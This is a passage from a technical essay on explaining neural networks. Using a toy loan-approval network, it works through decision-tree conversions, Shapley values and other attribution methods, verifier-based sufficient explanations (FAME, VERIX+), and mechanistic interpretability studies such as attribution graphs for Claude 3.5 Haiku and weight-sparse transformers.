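The tree can also be very large. Each unit can be active or inactive, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 units. Many of these patterns may be impossible, as in Aytekin's example. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit's test corresponds to a line in a plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 patterns can occur. This limit rises quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs it is about 19 trillion, and with 100 or more inputs all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur.

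Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training record reaches. This would make the tree much smaller, but it would then have no output for a new applicant who belongs at one of those leaves. A large tree is hard to avoid because a network represents a tree very compactly, and converting it means writing out every leaf. Jaakkola and Lee prove in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with weighted-sum tests and 2ᴹ leaves.

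### Symbolic trees that drop small contributions

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, try to build a tree whose tests use named inputs, such as "temperature: warm". Their program runs the network on a chosen set of inputs and works backwards from each output. It keeps a connection only if it contributes at least a certain share of the sum in the unit it leads to. The remaining connections form a path from the input values to that output, and the program merges these paths into one tree.

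The method does not guarantee that the tree's outputs equal the network's, despite the word "equivalent" in the title. For example, if ten inputs each contribute 0.1 to a sum of 1, and the program ignores any contribution below 20%, it would drop all ten, which together make up the whole sum. Seidel and Borghoff acknowledge that settings that make the paths clearer also make them less accurate. The program also builds the tree only from the inputs the user supplied.

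They say that their prototype handles larger networks, including ones for images, but they don't give the sizes of the networks they tested. They also give no fidelity figures, leaving that measurement to future work, and they warn that computation grows with a network's depth. Their claim to have shown that the method is efficient therefore has little support, and it is unclear how large a network it can handle.

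### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin's first argument against explaining opaque models applies to both kinds of tree. A tree that imitates the network is sometimes wrong about what the network does, and a tree that reproduces it exactly makes the network unnecessary.

A lender can deal with part of the first problem by running both models on every applicant. With 96% fidelity, they will disagree on about 40 applicants in 1,000, and the lender will know which ones. For the other 960, the tree gives the same output as the network, but possibly for the wrong reason. Suppose again that every past applicant with a guarantor, and no one else, applied at one branch. If the network relies on the guarantor, a tree that tests for the branch instead would still agree with it on every past loan. A surrogate that learns only from past records would not expose this mistake, but TREPAN might, because it draws each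 feature separately and so generates applicants who have a guarantor but applied elsewhere.

Two descriptions can give the same outputs without being equally easy to understand, which answers the second half of the dilemma. "Add the two scores and cap the total at 1" is exactly what the lending network computes, and it is much clearer than the formulas for h1 and h2. Similarly, a reader can see the negative squares in Aytekin's five leaves but not easily in the weights. A perfectly faithful explanation can therefore teach a reader something, even though it adds nothing to the model's outputs.

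Rudin could accept this and recommend using the clearer version instead of the network. That is good advice when a short exact version exists, though the network may still have been worth training, since the trees of Craven and of Frosst and Hinton were more accurate than comparable trees trained without a network. The advice doesn't help when the only known exact restatement of a large network is an enormous tree. The lender then still has to choose between a short explanation that is sometimes wrong and an exact one that is too long to read.

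### Whether being a tree is enough

An applicant needs only her own path through the tree, but in an exact tree even this can be too long. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units that classifies images of 784 pixels, each path has 100 tests with 784 weights each, unless some tests are redundant. These 78,400 weights are the network's first-layer weights, so following the path means doing most of the arithmetic in the trace. The same formula applies to every image with the same activation pattern, but the reader has to do the arithmetic again to find out whether another image has that pattern.

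An exact tree may also leave out how the network reached its output. The shorter network from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), has the same two-leaf tree as the lending network once the unnecessary test is removed. A reader can use the tree to prove what either network returns, but cannot tell from it which one the lender used.

A tree is therefore traceable only if the path to its conclusion is short and the reader can understand the tests along it. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the features. If a and c have the same sign, the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has real solutions exactly when b²/ac is at least 4. A tree given this ratio as a feature learned a threshold close to 4 and classified every equation correctly. Networks given only a, b and c were right 99.3% of the time. An exact tree converted from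 a ReLU network of this kind would test only weighted sums of a, b and c, none of which equals b²/ac.

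## Which inputs mattered: attribution scores and proofs of sufficiency

An applicant may not mind how a network calculates its output as long as she can find out which facts about her mattered. One method gives each fact a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed. Another finds a set of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. For the low-income applicant with a guarantor, the first method gives her income a score of −1/8, while the second leaves out her income.

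### Shapley values for one applicant

The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. For a model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

Suppose all four possible inputs are equally likely. The lending network approves three of them, so its average output is 3/4. The output for (0, 1) is 1, so the two scores have to add up to 1/4.

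The scores are calculated by revealing the applicant's features one at a time and recording how each changes the average. If her income is revealed first, the only inputs still possible are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the average falls to 1/2. Revealing the guarantor then raises it to 1. If the guarantor is revealed first, the average rises to 1 immediately, and revealing her income changes nothing. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of the changes it produces in the two orders.

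| Order of learning | Change due to x1 | Change due to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then guarantor | 3/4 → 1/2, or −1/4 | 1/2 → 1, or +1/2 |
| Guarantor, then income | 1 → 1, or 0 | 3/4 → 1, or +1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1/8 | +3/8 |

For a model with m features, let v(S) be the average output over all inputs that match the applicant's on the features in the set S. The score of feature i is then a sum over every set S that leaves i out:

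score(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always 1/2. With m features, each score is a sum over 2ᵐ⁻¹ sets S, far too many to compute for a photograph. SHAP, the program that made these scores popular, therefore estimates them from samples.

The scores depend on who else applies. If 90% of applicants had a guarantor and half of them still had a high income, the average output would be 0.95. The same applicant's scores would be −0.025 for her income and 0.075 for her guarantor, although neither she nor the network had changed.

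### Slopes and local surrogates

Other methods start from the network's behaviour close to one input. The gradient is the list of slopes showing how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For an image, it has one slope per pixel, so engineers can display it as a picture, called a gradient map or saliency map.

The second version of the lending network shows a weakness of this method. It takes an income score, x1, and the share of the loan that a guarantor covers, x2, and outputs x1 + x2, capped at 1. The applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.7 is above the cap, so a small change in either input makes no difference and both slopes are 0, even though she would lose her approval without the guarantor.

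Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging each feature's slope along a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the applicant's, then multiplying that average by the change in the feature. If the baseline is (0, 0), the slopes are 1 for the first 77% of the line and 0 after that, so the scores are about 0.46 and 0.54. They add up to 1, the difference between the baseline's output and the applicant's. If the baseline is (1, 1), the whole line lies above the cap and both scores are 0.

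LIME is a surrogate like the trees in the previous section, but it approximates the network only near one input. It creates random variations of the input, runs the network on them and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the scores. For the same applicant, both weights would be 0 if every variation stayed above the cap, and positive if the variations spread widely enough for some to fall below it.

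### What a person can infer from the scores

An attribution can look plausible even if it has little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing the weights in some layers of a trained network with random ones. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the layers nearest the output were randomised. These maps mostly traced the edges in the picture.

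Passing this check does not make a map useful. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help her, and a regulator may want to know whether the output responds to her district at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only the scores can answer such questions. They proved a negative result for every method with two properties:

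- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average or baseline output.
- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose income scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the applicant's is 0.5. Model A returns the income score, and model B returns 1 minus the income score. Both return 0.5 for this applicant and 0.5 on average, so by completeness her income gets an attribution of 0 in both. Yet a higher income would raise her output in A and lower it in B. Her income also gets an attribution of 0 in a third model that returns 0.5 for everyone.

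Conversely, the applicant's score can change even when the model's behaviour near her does not. If an engineer changes model A only for incomes above 0.6, so that its average rises to 0.6, her score becomes −0.1.

The theorem generalises this example. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, if the possible models are varied enough, some model with the first behaviour has the same score as some model with the second. In the worst case, any rule for inferring the behaviour from the scores then has success rates for the two behaviours that add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem does not cover the lending network with two yes-or-no inputs, because it requires features with more than a few values, or models that are plain weighted sums, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

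A theorem about the worst case doesn't rule out that attribution scores might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images.

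Shapley values compare an applicant with the average applicant, while these tests concern changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. A defender of Shapley values could fairly object that the tests measure the wrong thing, but people do use the scores to predict the effects of changes. For example, one study of cancer trials concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's result.

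Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and rerunning the model to find out how those changes affect its output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether 10 features affect an output by more than 1% when each may change by 5%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. A lender can use the same method, without SHAP, to produce the kind of statement that the Court of Justice suggested.

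*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even in a simpler model with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. The applicant who meets both of the lender's conditions shows why groups can help. Her two Shapley values are 1/8 each, and she can't tell from them that either condition alone would have been enough.

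### Facts that guarantee the output

A sufficient explanation can state exactly that. Let f be the model, v the applicant's input and R the range of inputs under consideration. A set S of features is sufficient if the following holds:

For every input x in R, if x matches v on every feature in S, then f(x) = f(v).

A sufficient set of features is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Researchers also call a minimal set an abductive explanation. For (0, 1), the only minimal set is {x2}, as it was for the tree. The applicant who meets both conditions has two minimal explanations, and the one who meets neither has only one, which contains both features.

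| Input | Output | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −3/8 | −3/8 | x1 and x2 together |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1/8 | +3/8 | x2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +3/8 | −1/8 | x1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | +1/8 | +1/8 | x1 alone, or x2 alone |

The guarantor's score falls from 3/8 to 1/8 when the applicant also has a high income, although a guarantor secures approval in both cases.

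A sufficient explanation is a deduction with the unnecessary premises removed. For example, "The network approves everyone with a guarantor, and she has a guarantor" entails that the network approves her. Unlike a trace of the network's computation, this explanation also covers other applicants who have a guarantor.

Marques-Silva also describes contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change could reverse the output. A contrastive explanation must include at least one feature from every sufficient explanation, because otherwise an unchanged sufficient explanation would still guarantee the output. This is why the applicant who meets both conditions would have to lose both before the network's output changed to a refusal. A feature therefore appears in some sufficient explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one.

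### Scores for features that are not needed

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use this to criticise Shapley values. They call a feature irrelevant to an output if it appears in no minimal sufficient explanation. Income is irrelevant to the approval of the applicant with only a guarantor, but its score is −1/8. In this case the guarantor at least has the larger score.

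In their main example, the irrelevant feature has the largest score. A lending version of the example is a program that flags an application for review if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three warning signs is present. The program does not flag a new customer with no warning signs. The absence of all three signs guarantees this, whether or not she is new. With all 16 possible inputs equally likely, each absent sign has a score of −0.120, and being a new customer has a score of +0.172.

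To find out how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. Counted by input, this happened in 1,664 of 1,048,544 cases, or about 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

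The obvious reply is that the scores correctly measure something else. A program that never flags existing customers flags new customers more often than average, and the positive score reflects this. Similarly, someone who knew only that an applicant had a low income should lower their estimate of her chances. Neither score implies that the feature was needed once everything else is known. Marques-Silva and Huang consider a related defence, that the irrelevant feature's score at least has the opposite sign from the others. They reply that being new played no part in setting the output and would play no part in changing it.

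Both sides have the arithmetic right but disagree about what "important" means. Early advocates of Shapley values claimed that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a score of 0. This is true of a feature that never affects any output, but a feature that makes no difference to this applicant can still get a nonzero score. A lender who tells the approved applicant that her low income "counted against her" is describing how low-income applicants fare on average. She is likely to take this as a claim about her own case, in which having a guarantor was enough for approval.

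Marques-Silva and Huang go further and call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which seems too strong if someone wants a comparison with the average. Their practical warning is stronger. SHAP only estimates Shapley values, and their earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), found little or no correlation between SHAP's estimates and the exact values. A lender who relies on SHAP may therefore get the wrong answer even to the question about averages.

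### Finding a sufficient explanation

A program can find a minimal sufficient explanation for a network much as it can for a tree, by freeing one feature at a time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give the standard procedure:

1. Start with every feature fixed at the applicant's value. This set is always sufficient.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in the chosen range.
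3. Ask a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, whether the output can now change.
4. If it cannot change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
5. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

For the applicant who meets both conditions, suppose the program frees her income first. Having a guarantor is still enough for approval, so income stays free. If the program then frees the guarantor as well, the inputs could be (0, 0), which the network refuses, so the guarantor goes back into the explanation. If the program had started with the guarantor, the explanation would have been her income.

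One pass is enough because, as Marques-Silva points out, fixing more features never invalidates a guarantee. If freeing a feature could change the output while many others were fixed, it still could after the program frees some of the others. As with trees, the result is minimal but may not be the smallest possible.

The verifier makes this a proof. Anchors, a popular program that also looks for sets of features that determine an output, tests its candidates on random samples instead. Marques-Silva reports the results of checking Anchors' sets for boosted trees with a logic-based program. On a lending dataset, 97% of the sets were sufficient and minimal, but 99.7% were insufficient on a dataset of German borrowers and 84.4% were insufficient on a COMPAS dataset.

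These failure rates come from a harsh test of Anchors, in which a set counts as insufficient if even one input breaks the guarantee. That input might be a combination of features no real person has, and later checks that excluded some impossible combinations gave less negative results on average. Still, a similar pattern appears with other methods and with neural networks. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues compared their proven explanations of neural networks with explanations from methods that rely on rules of thumb, and reported that most of the rule-of-thumb explanations were not sufficient.

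### Proving that an output cannot change

Step 3 is easy for a single decision tree but hard for a neural network. If the output can change, one counterexample proves it, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once. If the output cannot change, the verifier has to rule out a change for every input in the range, and there are infinitely many inputs when features vary continuously.

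An exact verifier for ReLU networks works through a finite set of possible activation patterns, but their number can double with each unit, as the number of leaves does in an exact tree. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The deletion procedure has to solve one such problem for each feature, or 784 for a small picture of a handwritten digit.

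Many verifiers therefore calculate bounds guaranteed to contain the output rather than its exact range. The simplest method carries an interval through each step of the network. In a small network from Bassan and colleagues, fixing two of three features keeps the winning class's total between 46 and 55 and the other class's between 15 and 22. These intervals do not overlap, so the two features are sufficient.

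Intervals can also be too wide to prove something true. If the scores of the applicant with 0.6 and 0.7 can each vary by up to 0.1 either way, x1 + x2 lies between 1.1 and 1.5. So h1 also lies between 1.1 and 1.5, and h2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The intervals therefore place the output, h1 − h2, between 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The lender approves only if the output reaches 1, so these bounds do not prove that she keeps her approval, even though the output is exactly 1 for every input in this range.

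The intervals fail because they allow h1 to be at its lowest while h2 is at its highest, although both rise and fall together. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each hidden value as a formula in the original inputs. Here h1 is x1 + x2 and h2 is x1 + x2 − 1, so their difference is always 1 and the proof succeeds. Linear bounds also become approximate when a unit might be active for some inputs in the range and inactive for others.

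Both kinds of bounds are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true. They are also incomplete, because a failed proof does not show that the output can change. A deletion procedure that uses them may therefore keep some features it could have freed. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it may be longer than necessary.

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network to make it easier to verify. They merge units that behave alike and widen the output into an interval to cover the resulting error. Any explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. Their program then restores the merged units in stages and can drop more features from the explanation at each stage. If it continues to the end, the explanation is minimal for the original network.

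### FAME and VERIX+

Asking about one feature at a time is slow, so newer programs try to free many at once. They cannot simply test each feature with the others fixed and free all that pass. For the applicant who meets both conditions, either feature can vary safely if the other is fixed, but if both vary, the network might refuse her.

VERIX+ uses an exact verifier, Marabou, to test groups of features, and its results depend on the order in which it tests them. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does not choose an order in advance. The program uses linear bounds to calculate how much each feature could, at worst, reduce the winning class's lead over each rival. It can free any group of features whose combined worst-case reductions are smaller than that lead.

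In one of their examples, the winning class leads one rival by 10 and another by 20. Three features could reduce these leads by the following amounts:

| Feature | Reduction of the lead of 10 | Reduction of the lead of 20 | Largest share of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME tries C first because it uses the smallest share of either lead, and then tries A. Together they reduce the leads by 5 and 11, so both can be free. Adding B would bring the first reduction to 12, more than the lead of 10, so B stays fixed.

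The bounds are loose when every feature can vary, so FAME first calculates them assuming that only a limited number vary at once, and frees no more than that number. After freeing a group, it recalculates the bounds and looks for another group to free. An optional final run of VERIX+ removes any unneeded features that FAME could not free.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the programs on four networks, two that classify handwritten digits and two that classify traffic signs. They report the average size of an explanation and the average time to find it on an ordinary Apple computer:

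| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

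FAME by itself was faster on every network, by a factor of 25 on the last one. Its explanations were smaller than VERIX+'s on three networks but larger on the fully connected network for signs, so the paper's claim of "consistent gains" in size does not hold. FAME can find smaller explanations than VERIX+, even though VERIX+ guarantees minimal ones, because "minimal" means only that no single feature can be removed. VERIX+ can reach a minimal set of 338 features when a quite different set of 322 is also sufficient.

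These networks are tiny by current standards. The fully connected one for digits has two hidden layers of 10 units and about 8,000 weights and biases. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried ResNet-2B, a deeper network for small colour photographs, in which one layer has 102,400 weights. Exact verification ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed about 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed about 476, but took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre chip.

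However, the paper gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure on ResNet-2B, and it does not explain the difference. An explanation includes about half or about three quarters of the picture, depending on which figure is right.

### What the guarantee covers

An explanation that includes three quarters of a picture helps a reader little, however rigorous its proof. Even on the digits, the smallest averages were 114 and 224 of 784 pixels, or about 15% and 29%. Readers also can't tell from a list of pixels what the network recognised, and a tree that tests single pixels has the same problem.

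The guarantee also depends on the range R, and a wider range can require more facts in the explanation. Take the applicant with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 again. If each score can vary by up to 0.1, the total cannot fall below 1.1, so she keeps her approval with neither score fixed, and her explanation is empty. If each can vary by up to 0.2, the total could fall to 0.9, so one score has to stay fixed. If each can vary by up to 0.4, either score alone could lower the total to 0.9, so both have to stay fixed.

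In the FAME experiments, each value could vary by at most 0.05 in images of digits and 0.01 in images of signs. On the usual scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.05 is barely visible. If an explanation leaves out a pixel, slightly brightening or darkening that pixel would not affect the output, even if the other omitted pixels changed by similar amounts. The output might still change if the pixel went from black to white or if someone covered that part of the picture.

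This matters for finding mistakes like the one in the tank story. If the sky pixels guaranteed the output "friendly" whatever the rest of the photograph showed, an engineer would know that the network was not using the tank. If the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the rest, the network might still be relying on the tank, because changes such as darkening it slightly leave it in the photograph. A wider range would settle the question, but it makes the bounds looser and the explanation longer.

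A sufficient explanation does not show that the output is correct. When the network labelled a horse as a Great Dane, that label also had a sufficient explanation, which would be the whole picture if no smaller part was sufficient.

Shapley values and sufficient explanations depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. The lending network, the shorter formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and the decision tree give the same output for each of the four inputs, so they have the same Shapley values and sufficient explanations. To learn how the network arrived at an approval, an engineer has to examine its hidden values.

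## Recovering the steps inside a network

The lending network approves the applicant who has only a guarantor because h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. In a network with billions of hidden values, an engineer can read every value and still not know which ones matter or what they represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking for intermediate steps that could serve the same purpose as a tree's tests, each with a meaning that a person can state and a known effect on what follows.

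### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property that a network's internal activity represents, such as "this text mentions Texas". A circuit is a group of units or features, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable step. An intervention is a change an engineer makes to the internal activity while the network runs, to see how the output changes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count activity as representing a property when it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an engineer can make the activity misrepresent the property. In the lending network, h1 meets all three criteria for the number of conditions an applicant satisfies. It equals that number, and the output would never reach 1 without it. An engineer can make it misrepresent the number by setting h1 to 1 for the applicant with a low income and no guarantor, whose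 hidden values are both 0. The output becomes 1 − 0 = 1, and the network approves someone who meets neither condition.

Interventions can also distinguish networks that always give the same outputs, such as the lending network and the shorter formula, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Raising h1 by 1 raises the lending network's output by 1, but raising the formula's only hidden value by 1 lowers its output by 1.

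In a large network, single units rarely have one meaning. Researchers suspect this is partly because networks represent more properties than they have units, a phenomenon called superposition. For example, two units could store three properties as the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and later layers could tell them apart as long as only one occurred at a time. The first unit would then respond to two unrelated properties. Researchers therefore usually look for patterns across many units and treat each pattern as a feature.

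### Addition on a clock

An early success came from a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues used a 113-hour clock, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on about 30% of the sums, and it eventually answered the others correctly, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

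They found that the network turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles A and B using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

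It then gives each possible answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. The right answer's neighbours are 30° away and score 0.87, which is only slightly lower. On a second dial, where each hour is 150°, those neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives the right answer 2 and every wrong answer at most 1. The trained network used several such dials.

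To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's activity. The network's answers got worse when they removed one of the dials it used, but not when they removed activity outside those dials.

This gives a reader a short argument that covers every sum, which the trace of a large network does not. The argument assumes exact cosines, but the network only approximates them. Accounting for the approximation takes further work, such as a compact proof, which bounds the network's accuracy without checking every input. The network's way of adding was also easier to recognise because mathematicians already knew it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the result as evidence that some networks learn genuine algorithms, but they accept that others may memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

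### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have taken the same steps or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

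The method comes from a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the layers that process each position in the text separately. It has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for a typical token.
2. They run the sentence through the model and record the active features. Wherever the replacement's values differ from the model's, they add an error term to make up the difference.
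3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. They read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group features with related meanings.

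In the graph for this sentence, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the output more likely to be a capital. The two branches meet and raise the score of "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of features in Haiku. They chose the groups and their labels before running the tests.

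| Change inside Haiku | What Haiku then wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The California features came from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. This swap is the most convincing of the three tests, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. Some of the changes the researchers measured inside the model are weaker evidence, because their technique holds the activity fixed up to a chosen layer, and effects before that layer are certain to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to the effects on the output.

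The researchers also found a step they had not expected, which answers the possible objection that anyone would have guessed the Texas step and that they found what they were looking for. Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". They expected it to choose the rhyme on reaching the end of the line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

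The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku used the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time, and both added to the score of the same word. Its conclusion therefore depends on a sum over many paths, more like the vote of a random forest than the single path of a decision tree. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is a route Haiku did use, but identifying it doesn't show that the other routes were unnecessary.

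Haiku's arithmetic has a similar structure. For 36 + 59, some features track the rough size of the sum, while others respond to last digits of 6 and 9 and favour answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues describe several heuristics working in parallel, with hardly any feature representing the full answer until the last layers. If the sum were certain to lie between 90 and 99, a last digit of 5 would entail 95. But the features only estimate the size, so 95 is the most likely answer and does not follow deductively.

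### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement is one source of loss. Its average reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without correction. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The error terms in a graph restore the right output, but nobody can interpret them. When Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words.

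The graphs also don't explain why a language model's attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, select particular positions. The method copies those selections from the model. In one example, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention picks out that word because it followed "Aunt" the first time. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B for the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

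A tree's path includes tests answered "no", such as x1 = 0 in the lending tree, but attribution graphs normally show only active features. They can therefore omit part of the explanation when an output depends on a feature staying inactive. Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why it invents an answer about a name it only partly recognises, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive, and has to think of adding them to the graph.

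Even a visible feature may be mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as "the sum ends in 5", because the texts they read had such sums after the feature became active. They corrected the label by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of cases for features connected with refusals or opinions.

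Errors in an attribution graph also grow with the length of the chain, so every added link makes the account less certain, whereas a deduction is equally safe with any number of valid steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects agreed reasonably well one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

### Networks trained to have simple circuits

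Engineers can make a network's steps easier to recover by training it to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program looked for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activity. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left everything else intact, performance fell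 sharply.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model writes. A reader can follow these steps almost as easily as a path in a decision tree.

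A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, for a nested list, two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. The same two in 40 tokens average 0.05, so it wrongly writes one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the complete model did make it. They could also induce the opposite mistake by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

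Such predictions are better evidence than a good fit to the examples used to find the circuit. But the bracket circuit is a favourable case. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match the best models.

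They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a learned translation between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The procedure worked less well on a second task.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a large fraction of the weights can be explained individually in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. This fraction includes weights set to zero, which are easy to explain because they do nothing, but the paper finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights is interpretable too.

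### Words that the model does not write

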